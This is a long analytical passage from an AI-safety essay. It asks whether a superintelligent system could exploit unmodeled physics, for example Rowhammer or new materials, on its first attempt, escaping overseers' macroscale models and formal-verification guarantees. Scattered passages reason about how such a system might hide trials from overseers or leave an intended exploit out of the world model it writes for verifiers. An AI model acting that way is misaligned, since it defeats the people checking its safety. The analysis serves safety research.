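| Frequency of extreme hops | One hundred-thousandth |

The kind of measurement error affects the exact rates but not the order. The top three quantities in the table are the ones in the standard diffusion equation. Machta and colleagues conclude that nobody could infer a water molecule's bond angle by watching particles diffuse in water.

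Their other example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site on a grid points up or down and influences its neighbours. They gave it 13 parameters, 12 for the influences between nearby sites and one for an external magnetic field. They calculated what an observer could learn from progressively sparser subsets of the sites, at the temperature where the magnet is on the verge of becoming magnetised. Two combinations of the parameters, which correspond to the temperature and the external field, remained almost as easy to measure as before, while the others became harder to measure as the subsets became sparser. In *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2018), Raju, Machta and Sethna later derived this pattern mathematically for a broad class of physical systems.

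Excess kurtosis, which measures how much more often extreme values occur than in a bell curve, shows how severe the loss can be. If a single hop has excess kurtosis k, the total distance after t independent hops has excess kurtosis k/t. An estimate from N recorded distances has a standard error of about √(24/N). The effect is only as large as this error when k/t = √(24/N), which gives N = 24t²/k².

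With a million hops between observations, an observer would need N = 2.4 × 10¹³ records to make the signal equal to the noise (k = 1). With a microscope that resolved single hops, a few hundred records would make the signal about three times the noise.

One consequence of the same mathematics favours the first-attempt argument. Data on diffusion reveal almost nothing about the bond angle of water because diffusion hardly depends on it. A system that only needs to predict diffusion can therefore do without the bond angle. In general, details that coarse data don't reveal aren't needed to predict more coarse data of the same kind.

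An exploit of unmodeled physics is unlikely to resemble the behaviour in existing data. It produces an effect that the macroscale model does not predict, and such effects often depend on details that average out in normal operation. Rowhammer, for example, depends on how strongly neighbouring rows of a memory chip disturb each other, and years of records from a chip that stores data correctly would reveal little about that.

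Fisher information also assumes that the reasoner already has the right equations and needs only their parameter values. Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, distinguishes three ways a scientific model can change: scientists can revise its parameter values, switch to another model they were already considering, or switch to one nobody had conceived of. The Cramér–Rao bound covers only the first. Finding the right equations may take more data, so the bound may understate the data needed, which would favor the first-attempt argument.

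### Records of fine measurements

The best reply to all this is that some existing data are fine-grained. The published record includes microscope images, spectra, crystal structures and the results of particle collisions. Chemists know the bond angle of water from spectroscopy, and anyone can look it up, although diffusion cannot reveal it. Machta and colleagues themselves expect no hierarchy of well-measured and badly measured parameter combinations when experiments isolate one parameter at a time. Much of the scientific literature describes such experiments.

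This reply considerably weakens the lesson of the falling apple. As titotal says, people discovered the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time, and an AI system would need those experiments, but people have already done them. In *That Alien Message*, humanity also reads the aliens' physics papers before it acts, and learns more from the experiments than the aliens did. The information limit is therefore a serious obstacle only for physics that nobody has measured precisely.

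Theory can sometimes extend what we know to finer scales. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, discusses the strong nuclear force, whose strength changes with the distance at which physicists probe it. From a measurement at one scale, physicists can use the theory to predict the strength at every other scale, including smaller ones, and experiments agree closely with the predictions. Adlam argues that the equations linking one scale to another can generally be run in both directions, except at special points where different starting values lead to the same result.

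The kurtosis example shows how this can be consistent with the finding that coarse observation destroys information. Anyone who measures k/t can recover k by multiplying by t, but that also multiplies the measurement error by t, so the result may be too imprecise to be useful.

Adlam describes two further obstacles. The equations may contain a term that is too small to notice at large scales but important at small ones, and there can be infinitely many candidates for it. They may also omit an entire field, such as that of a heavy particle, and no calculation on the included fields will recover it. Inference from large scales to small ones therefore works best when physicists already know which terms and fields the equations should contain.

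### Unknown forces at everyday energies

For unknown fundamental laws, it matters whether anything useful is left to find. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists completely know the laws governing the particles and forces that underlie everyday life. He counts biology, chemistry, existing technology and everything else people normally encounter as everyday life, but not black holes, the early universe or dark matter.

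His argument relies on effective field theory, a way of describing physics at one scale without knowing what happens at smaller ones. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) gives historical examples. Newton described the solar system accurately while treating the planets as points, and physicists studied the forces inside atomic nuclei in the 1930s, three decades before anyone conceived of quarks. These theories worked without the finer details because the data hardly depended on them, which is also why the data revealed little about those details.

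An effective field theory has a cutoff, an energy per particle above which it isn't meant to apply. Unknown physics above the cutoff can affect low-energy results in two ways. It can change constants that physicists measure anyway, or it can add terms that shrink as the energy falls further below the cutoff. Physicists can therefore estimate where the theory should fail. Newton's theory of gravity gave no such estimate, so nobody could tell in advance whether it would fail for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or something else.

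What Carroll calls the Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Accelerators have tested it thoroughly up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, which he takes as the cutoff. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, and nuclear reactions in the Sun involve 10⁸ or less. He sets a generous upper limit of 10⁹ for everyday life. For a chemical process at 10 electronvolts, the ratio of energy to cutoff is 10⁻¹⁰, so the extra terms should change the result by no more than about one part in ten billion, assuming the numbers multiplying them are not extraordinarily large.

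That leaves the possibility of an undiscovered particle. Any particle that interacts with ordinary matter should also appear in collisions of ordinary matter, because quantum field theory relates the probabilities of the two processes. Measurements of Z boson decays at CERN rule out an unknown particle that weighs less than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts and interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Of the roughly 10²¹ neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with the body. Heavier particles could exist, but if they were common enough to have a significant effect, astronomers would have detected their gravity.

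Like gravity, a new force might also act between large objects even if its individual particles were undetectable. Experiments show that any such force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism. *Constraints on Theoretical Predictions Beyond the Standard Model from the Casimir Effect* (2021), a review of tabletop searches for such forces, suggests that tightening some of these limits may require new kinds of experiment. A superintelligence looking for weaker forces would probably face the same problem.

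It might do better by looking for small anomalies in existing precision measurements. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) notes that effective field theories let physicists test for unusual effects before they can reach the energies at which the underlying physics would appear directly. Such an anomaly would show that something was missing but usually not what it was, because many high-energy theories can produce the same small correction.

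### Objections to Carroll's argument

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that leading thinkers would have made the same claim at many times in history, including in ancient Greece and after Newton. Carroll's answer to this objection is that effective field theory indicates where it will fail, which earlier theories did not.

That answer depends on the assumptions behind effective field theory. Carroll lists them as quantum mechanics, special relativity, the independence of widely separated events, and the existence of particle-like behaviour at low energies. Experiments support them very well, but he grants that any of them could be only approximately true. Nobody has rigorously proved that they lead to a quantum field theory, so he calls that claim a "folk theorem", a phrase he takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg.

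*Challenges to Effective Realism* discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher Laura Ruetsche, that the theories physicists consider may not include all the relevant ones. If they don't, showing that the theories considered all behave alike at low energies would not settle the matter. The paper defends the use of effective theories against this argument. Freeborn reaches a conclusion similar to Ruetsche's about models in other sciences. Such models can remain successful despite errors in many parameters, but this does not protect them against an alternative that nobody has conceived of.

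Adlam questions the more basic assumption that events at large scales depend entirely on events at smaller ones. But her challenge concerns scales far smaller than an atom, so it barely weakens Carroll's claim about everyday life.

The direct evidence also has a gap, because nobody can calculate from the Core Theory how a turbulent river or a new alloy should behave, and so nobody can check most everyday phenomena against it. Carroll's case depends on extending results from simple systems to complicated ones that contain the same particles at similar energies. This is reasonable, and I don't expect a river to contain a new force. But he says he is offering good reasons and not a proof, so a verifier could use his conclusion only as an assumption.

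### Consequences for each kind of unmodeled physics

The visibility argument is strongest for unknown fundamental laws. If Carroll is right, these laws have almost no everyday effects, so existing everyday data contain almost no trace of them, and using them would require conditions far outside everyday life. Carroll notes that undiscovered particles either need multi-billion-dollar accelerators to produce or interact too weakly to be of much use, and that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. Cosmic rays reach much higher energies than accelerators do, but nobody can aim them. A macroscale model that included large construction projects and electricity use would register an accelerator.

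Information theory offers much less reassurance about known effects that a modeller has left out. The mechanism is often already published, as with Rowhammer, and the missing information is usually the state of one particular device. Small manufacturing variations make some cells in a memory chip easier to disturb than others, and no paper lists the weak cells of a newly made chip. A system would have to test that chip or use an attack that works regardless of which cells are weak. This limits what the system could infer from existing data, but the missing measurements may be too small to change any macroscale variable.

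New materials and devices are a different case, because the relevant laws are known and, on Carroll's account, complete. Fisher information limits what anyone can learn from data about a parameter that theory leaves open, but not what they can deduce from known equations. If the system has the composition and structure of a new alloy, it may need no further data, only enough computing power to calculate the alloy's properties.

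## Whether calculation can replace physical trials

To calculate the properties of a new alloy or molecule, an AI would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs the electrons. Solving it exactly is impractical for all but the smallest systems.

### The cost of solving the equation

Calculation is difficult because electrons influence one another, so a quantum description must include a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. Suppose we divide the space around a molecule into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in total. One electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million possible arrangements, and N have 1,000ᴺ. A water molecule has 10 electrons, so describing it takes 10³⁰ numbers, and describing three water molecules takes 10⁹⁰. Many of these numbers are redundant because electrons are interchangeable, but the quantity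 needed still grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Density functional theory (DFT), the most widely used way around this, works with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. DFT would give the exact lowest energy if physicists knew the exact formula, but they have to approximate one term, for the electrons' effects on one another. They have proposed many approximations, known as functionals.

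One of the simplest methods of calculation treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas. It often predicts a band gap half the true size or less. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED. A more accurate method, called GW, comes much closer, but in a 2006 comparison with experiment even its most careful version was off by about 8 per cent for diamond and about 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

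More accurate methods also take longer to run. The running time of the simple functional grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of GW with the fourth power. If each took an hour for 100 electrons, then 10,000 electrons would take the simple functional 114 years on the same computer, and GW more than 11,000 years. A cube of silicon less than 4 nanometres wide contains 10,000 outer electrons. Simulating the motion of atoms adds more time, because each step covers only about a femtosecond. A process that lasts a millisecond, such as the folding of some proteins, needs a trillion steps.

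A superintelligence might find much better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they could be. No theorem guarantees a fast and accurate method for every material, but a designer could choose materials that existing methods describe well, just as Yudkowsky's protein designer could choose proteins that fold predictably.

Even an exact solution for pure silicon would not give the band gap of a particular block, because that also depends on the block's impurities, temperature and pressure, which somebody has to measure. Materials scientists therefore mostly use calculation to reduce the number of trials. They reject most candidates with a rough calculation and most of the rest with a slower one, then make the few that remain in a laboratory.

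### Learned simulators and quantum computers

Machine learning has greatly reduced the amount of computation needed to use DFT. Researchers run DFT on many small arrangements of atoms and train a neural network to reproduce the energies and forces. The network can then simulate much larger systems for much longer. The initial calculations can be enormous, but nobody has to repeat them. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains more than 100 million DFT calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours. At five watts per processor core, that is 30 gigawatt-hours, which could be enough to register in a model that tracked energy use. But Meta has published the results, and downloading them takes almost no energy.

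A network trained on DFT reproduces DFT's errors, but developers can train one on more accurate calculations instead. Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, was trained on very accurate calculations for small molecules. It predicts the energy needed to break such molecules into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, an accuracy that chemists generally consider as good as an experiment's. This result favours the first-attempt argument because the improvement came from more computation and not from new laboratory data, but it does not show that the same approach would work for a new alloy.

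Quantum computers could avoid the exponential growth for some problems, because describing the state of n quantum bits (qubits) takes 2ⁿ numbers. In October 2025 Google used its 105-qubit Willow processor to help interpret magnetic resonance measurements of two molecules, one with 15 atoms and one with 28. Chemists could already study both by other means. Harder molecules need error correction, which uses many physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. A common test case is the metal cluster that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In 2021 researchers estimated that simulating it would take about four million physical qubits. Later estimates are much lower but still far exceed Willow's 105. While such machines remain rare, a macroscale model could include each one and who is using it.

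### Whether quantum theory predicts how water freezes

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is an essay sceptical of safety proofs about the physical world. In the discussion below it, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cited Carroll's argument that physicists have a complete theory of everyday physics. A commenter replied that nobody can derive everyday phenomena from that theory without repeatedly consulting measurements. In the commenter's example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it behaves under pressure, such as that it can form a dense crystal known as ice VII.

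Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulation, thought that a computer with unlimited power would get the freezing point right from the fundamental laws alone. The weak nuclear force and gravity have almost no effect on freezing, so it depends almost entirely on the electromagnetic interaction of electrons and nuclei, which physicists have tested extremely precisely. The commenter also considered whether researchers adjust their approximations until the answer matches experiment. For decades, density functional theory (DFT) gave band gaps that were too small, and everybody in the field knew it, which suggests that researchers were not making such adjustments. But this commenter probably agreed that the difficulty of the calculation is a serious problem for formal verification.

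Simulations have met much of the challenge. *Phase Diagram of a Deep Potential Water Model* describes a neural network trained on calculations with the DFT functional SCAN and used at pressures of up to about 500,000 atmospheres. The network correctly predicted all the stable forms of ice, including ice VII, except ice III and ice XV. *Homogeneous ice nucleation in an ab initio machine learning model of water* (2022) reports calculated rates at which ice crystals begin to form in moderately supercooled water, and these rates agree with measurements to within the error of the calculation.

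Some predictions came before the measurements. Theorists had long predicted a "plastic" form of ice VII, in which the molecules keep their places in the crystal but rotate. Experimenters have now found evidence of it above about 470 kelvin and 40,000 atmospheres, according to the Centre for Science at Extreme Conditions' *Research Highlights*. The University of Edinburgh's *Ice ice baby* describes the discovery of ice XXII, whose crystal has a lower symmetry that theorists predicted almost 30 years ago for ice at very high pressure. These cases are especially good evidence for calculation because nobody could have adjusted the predictions to match observations not yet made.

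Calculations predict finer details less reliably. *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (2025) compares four DFT functionals with MB-pol, a model fitted to more accurate quantum calculations on small groups of water molecules. Two of the functionals correctly predict that liquid water is densest slightly above its freezing point, while the other two put the maximum density below it. All four wrongly predict that the quantum motion of the atomic nuclei raises the melting temperature. MB-pol agrees qualitatively with experiment on every property tested. Bore and Paesani had already used MB-pol to simulate water's phase diagram in *Realistic phase diagram of water from "first principles" data-driven quantum simulations* (2023).

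Someone with no measurements of water could still have a good theoretical reason to trust MB-pol, because it is based on more accurate calculations. If they had only the four functionals, they would see that two disagree with the other two about density, but would not know which pair was right. All four agree on the effect of nuclear motion, so nothing would warn them of the mistake. Water is also one of the most closely studied substances, and MB-pol's developers built the model specifically for it. A designer working with a new material would have to build such a model and judge its accuracy without measurements to compare it with.

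### Chaos and the pinball table

Some systems are unpredictable even when their equations are easy to solve. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how long anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless table. Two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, leave at slightly different angles, and move further apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks and R is their radius. With L = 5 centimetres and R = 2 centimetres, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce.

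An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres (10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres) after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. With a more realistic starting error of a tenth of a millimetre, prediction fails after four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise would extend the prediction by only eight bounces.

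Heninger mistakenly attributes the limit of 12 bounces to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces, though the vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably make the prediction fail sooner. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, since even ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

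Some properties of a chaotic system can be predicted. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but that people can often predict a chaotic system's statistics. The molecules in water also move chaotically, yet simulations can predict which form of ice is stable. In the discussion of safety proofs, Omohundro noted that simulating a system step by step is only one way to learn about it. One can prove from the equation for a weight on a spring that its total energy stays constant, which limits its motion forever. Similarly, a verifier who doesn't know where a pinball will go may still be able to prove that it never leaves the table. Chaos can therefore hinder an attacker who needs the ball in a particular place more than it hinders the verifier.

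An attacker may also be able to avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps whose effect they can predict. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a critic objects that the figure of 12 bounces therefore sets no limit on a player's skill, and asks whether 13 or 1,200 bounces would have led to a different conclusion. The critic is right that a limit on prediction need not limit control. A player who watches the ball and corrects its course after every bounce never needs to predict 12 bounces ahead. The player makes these corrections within a single attempt, and so can succeed without earlier trials.

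A real table raises a different problem, because its bumpers are worn and its surface is uneven. A commenter on another essay, *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, argues that even an unlimited intelligence could not play such a table expertly after seeing only a photograph of it. But instead of playing the thousands of games that a person needs, it could roll the ball across the surface in several directions, hit each bumper from a few angles and record the results with a camera. The commenter thinks the same is true of molecular machinery, where a designer could measure a library of small structures and predict the properties of many more. Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments but not eliminate them. A few minutes of rolling a ball would also be much harder to notice than months of practice.

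### Trials as a source of facts

In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that trials matter only because they reveal facts about the environment. In his toy model, a practical skill is a rule of the form "in environment E, with goal G, take action A". Anyone who fully knows E and G can work out A, so a record of past attempts adds nothing. For example, someone who had forgotten how to play tic-tac-toe would see that the centre is a good first move as soon as they reread the rules.

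Commenters objected that the model assumes what people need trials to discover. Nobody has a complete description of a rocket engine or a human body, as they do of the rules of tic-tac-toe. Ruthenis agreed that he had been imprecise, but replied that a designer can learn the necessary facts without testing the thing itself. He argued that small experiments without rockets could reveal the physics that matters to a rocket, and the first rocket could then work. He thinks engineers rarely do this because it costs too much. Citing AlphaFold, he also suggests that existing data may already contain nearly everything needed to design nanotechnology, but he calls this an informal judgement.

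The toy model also leaves out the computation needed to get from E to A. The Schrödinger equation and a list of atoms may describe a material completely, but its properties can still take too long to calculate. A trial is then useful even to someone who knows every relevant fact, because testing the material reveals its properties without the calculation. One commenter observed that it can be cheaper to build and test a nanoscale device than to simulate it.

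Ruthenis's rocket example is a problem for the visibility argument even though it involves experiments. Overseers watching for rocket tests would see only small studies of combustion, materials and fluid flow. The designer would still need trials, but these might not register, or overseers might not recognise their purpose.

### Designs that tolerate ignorance

In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler describes a way to design around missing knowledge, which he calls exploratory engineering. The designer uses only well-understood physics, keeps the parts simple, shields them from their surroundings, and leaves margins large enough to absorb remaining errors. Drexler offers such designs as evidence of what future engineers could build rather than as instructions for building it.

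Suppose a molecular arm must place a part within 0.1 nanometres of its target at room temperature. Heat makes the arm vibrate, with a typical displacement of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, and the arm misses about once in 1.7 million attempts. If the true stiffness is only a quarter of that, the vibration doubles and the arm misses once in 80 attempts. A designer whose stiffness estimate could be off by a factor of four can aim for 40 newtons per metre, which ensures a stiffness of at least 10 without requiring the exact value.

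Margins work when the designer knows which quantities are uncertain and roughly by how much. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that Drexler had the chemistry right. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine for placing individual atoms would need more manipulators than could fit around the reaction, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such manipulators. His machines would guide reactive molecules into position, and enzymes already guide reactions without them. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

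In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered this kind of manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*, a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems could perform, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee was judging what people could predict in 2006, so its conclusion doesn't limit what a superintelligence could predict. But the error rate is still the right quantity to consider, because the chance of succeeding on the first attempt depends directly on it.

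Small errors add up quickly in a complex design. If every part has to work and the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole design works is the product of the chances for each part:

| Design | Chance that it works the first time |
|---|---|
| 100 parts, each 95 per cent likely to work | 0.6 per cent |
| 100 parts, each 99 per cent likely to work | 37 per cent |
| 100 parts, each 99.9 per cent likely to work | 90 per cent |
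| 5 parts, each 95 per cent likely to work | 77 per cent |

The table supports Drexler's preference for simple parts with large margins. It also suggests that a short exploit is much more likely to work the first time than a self-replicating machine.

A designer could also try many designs at once. With 100 independent designs that each have a 0.6 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. But designs produced by the same system from the same theory are unlikely to fail independently. If half the parts are common to all the designs, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, because all the shared parts have to work. If the designs share every part, it falls back to 0.6 per cent. The four water functionals, for example, all had the same error about nuclear motion. Building 100 designs also requires 100 physical attempts. Nearly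 all of them would fail, and a macroscale model might register them.

Spare parts have the same weakness. If a design has two copies of each of its 100 parts and needs only one of each pair to work, its chance of success rises from 0.6 per cent to 78 per cent, provided the copies fail independently. Random manufacturing defects would meet that condition, but if the designer has misunderstood how a part behaves, both copies fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise state that two redundant safety components that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n² only if their failures are independent.

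Exploratory engineering also assumes that the designer controls the device. Someone who builds a molecular arm can choose its stiffness and seal it in a vacuum, although making and sealing it leaves macroscale traces. An exploit like Rowhammer has to work on a chip that someone else designed, with margins that the attacker cannot choose and that the manufacturer may have set specifically to prevent such disturbances.

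### Whether the verifier would have an accurate model in time

The limits of calculation apply to verifiers too. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can plan reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is strongest when the plan depends on predicting a complicated system in detail. It is weaker when the planner corrects errors as they arise or uses margins to cover what is unknown, because such a planner can be reliable with a model that is accurate only for the situations it intends to create. Its reliability therefore does not show that anyone could model the system outside those situations.

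Even if the AI system has an accurate model, that model may exist only as patterns inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may sometimes be harder for people to understand. They hope that AI systems will write out models in a form that people can inspect. A system that intended to exploit an effect would have a reason to omit it from the written model, so the developers would need another way to find it.

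Overseers would have less time to respond to an exploit found by calculation. A physical research programme might give them months to notice it and correct the model. A system that calculates a new effect could use it as soon as the calculation finishes, while the verifier's developers would still have to discover the effect, add it to the model, have experts check the change and prove the system safe again. To be ready, the developers would have to search for omitted effects before releasing the system, with tools about as capable as the system itself.

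Omohundro proposes that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI system unless the request comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. The AI system would then do the work of proving, and checking a finished proof takes comparatively little computation. But the proof would still be about the existing model. Omohundro also notes that engineers build safe bridges by following rules they have tested over many years, and that a computer could check automatically whether a design follows those rules. A commenter replied that anyone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow all the rules and exploit the cases they do not cover. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He proposes proving safety against every action available to a specified class of adversaries, which again requires a model of what those actions can do.

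Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the guarantee also needs an upper limit on the model's error rate, and making the beliefs explicit does not provide one.

The effects that an attacker can calculate most reliably are generally those that physicists understand best, so the model's developers could calculate them too if they thought to look. But the developers would have to find every exploitable effect that the model omits. If there were 100 such effects and the developers had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each, they would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding them all. On average they would miss five, and the attacker would need to calculate only one of those correctly.

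## Tests of AI systems on discovering physical laws

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested how well current AI systems discover laws that the researchers already know. Some tests give the system only written records or data, as in the first-attempt argument. Others let the system run experiments in a simulated world, which could show how many trials a capable system needs.

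### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI system everything people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. In the main example, the cutoff is before Einstein published special relativity in 1905. A committee would reveal the chosen discovery only after the developers had fixed the system's design and training procedure. Historians of science would help write the questions, which should reflect what puzzled people at the time without suggesting that an answer exists. The system would pass if its ideas were formally equivalent to the historical theory, and it would be allowed to give up.

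The system can request experiments. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment that was possible at the time, but can refuse one that would have cost far more than the original discovery. If the system wants an instrument that did not yet exist, it has to invent it. Benrimoh and colleagues allow experiments because many discoverers relied on results from their own experiments, which earlier records would not contain.

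A pass alone would therefore not settle the dispute over trials. Deriving special relativity without requesting any experiments would be strong evidence that inference from records can replace trials for laws of this kind, but needing fifty experiments to derive it would support the visibility argument. The proposal limits the resources a system can use but scores only the theory, so testers would have to count the experiments separately.

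Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested a test based on records alone at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. With that cutoff, the model could read some of Einstein's early work on the problem, including his 1907 proposal that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Passing would therefore show that the model could develop Einstein's idea, but not that it could have thought of it.

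Failure would be even harder to interpret. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that AI systems learn best from large amounts of data, and that far less existed in 1905 than now. A system that failed on data from that time might still make comparable discoveries from today's. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) later presented the proposal to a wider audience of computer scientists.

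### Models trained on old texts

Several teams have run similar tests on small models. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*, describes a language model called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained it only on data from before 1900 and then described to it phenomena that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. One of the model's outputs was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy.

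Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment in which a passenger in a lift cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. This was a large hint towards general relativity, but according to Zhang, the model still failed in most cases and more often imitated the language of old texts than grasped how the phenomena were related.

The remark about pulses is weak evidence that the model inferred the idea. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries before Einstein, so a model trained on old books could have repeated a version of his idea. Einstein also proposed that a packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, which implies that brighter light of the same colour should release more electrons but not more energetic ones. The idea of pulses alone does not imply this.

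The cutoff also removed evidence that the discoverers had. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900, and Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that the energy of electrons ejected by light does not depend on the light's brightness. A tester can supply such facts in the prompt, but each one narrows the model's search.

Another model, talkie, learned from English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present it partly as a way to study how AI systems work in general. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training text. Talkie is about one thirtieth of the size and learned from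 less than 2 per cent as much text. When a model this small fails to discover quantum mechanics, we learn little about what a much more capable system could infer from the same text.

Successes are also suspect, because later knowledge can leak into a model's training data. Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, which means that some had leaked into its data. Leaks can occur because libraries record some publication dates wrongly and digitisation can mix modern text with old. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a smaller model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Levine and his colleagues closed one possible leak by using questions and answers from old reference works to teach talkie to converse, because examples written today would contain modern knowledge.

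Even a small leak of later text into a model's training data can spoil a test of whether it can discover a physical law. One misdated textbook that explains relativity would be enough to let the model recall the theory instead of inferring it.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Simulated data avoid this problem because the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave an AI model data on several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model learned from the data but produced a different law of gravity for each system, and that each law had its own errors.

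A model can predict orbits well without having learned the law behind them. A single planet's circular orbit shows how strongly its star pulls at one distance. To find how the pull changes with distance, we have to compare planets. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates at 4π²r/T². Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 1.881 years to complete an orbit. If we treat both orbits as circles, its acceleration is 1.524 ÷ 1.881², or 0.431, times the Earth's. That equals 1/1.524², as Newton's inverse-square law requires.

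A model trained to predict each planet's next position doesn't need to make this comparison, because it can repeat the planet's last orbit. This method fails for a spacecraft travelling between the Earth and Mars, which has no previous orbit to copy.

An exploit of unmodeled physics resembles the spacecraft more than the planets, so high accuracy on recorded data is poor evidence that a system could make such an exploit work on its first attempt. But the failure was not due to a lack of data, because Newton found the law from similar observations. A system that looked for one explanation of all the orbits could have found it too.

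### Deriving consequences and proposing principles

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that present language models are structurally incapable of the abduction that produced general relativity. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising, while induction finds patterns in many examples and deduction works out what follows from given premises. He thinks AI systems are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction.

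Zahavy's argument rests partly on the lack of data. Before 1915, the only known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The shift is 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so Newton's theory was wrong by less than one part in ten million of the total angle travelled. Zahavy expects that such a small error would give a system trained to reduce its prediction errors almost no reason to replace the theory. The system might instead add an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan.

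This shows a weakness in one way of training AI systems but does not show that the data were inadequate. An error should be compared with the precision of the measurement, not with the total distance travelled, and by that standard the shift was clearly real. Proposing another planet, Vulcan, was also reasonable at first, since astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by explaining similar irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Vulcan became less plausible as searches failed to find it.

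Zahavy accepts much of the first-attempt argument. He thinks a modern language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, and lost two years, because they mistakenly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy suggests current systems could in principle find such a mistake by systematically checking which assumptions conflict. Correcting their mistake required no experiment, so a faster thinker could have saved nearly all of that time.

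Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | Weather prediction with neural networks |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
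| C | A principle or mathematical framework | General relativity | None by July 2026 |

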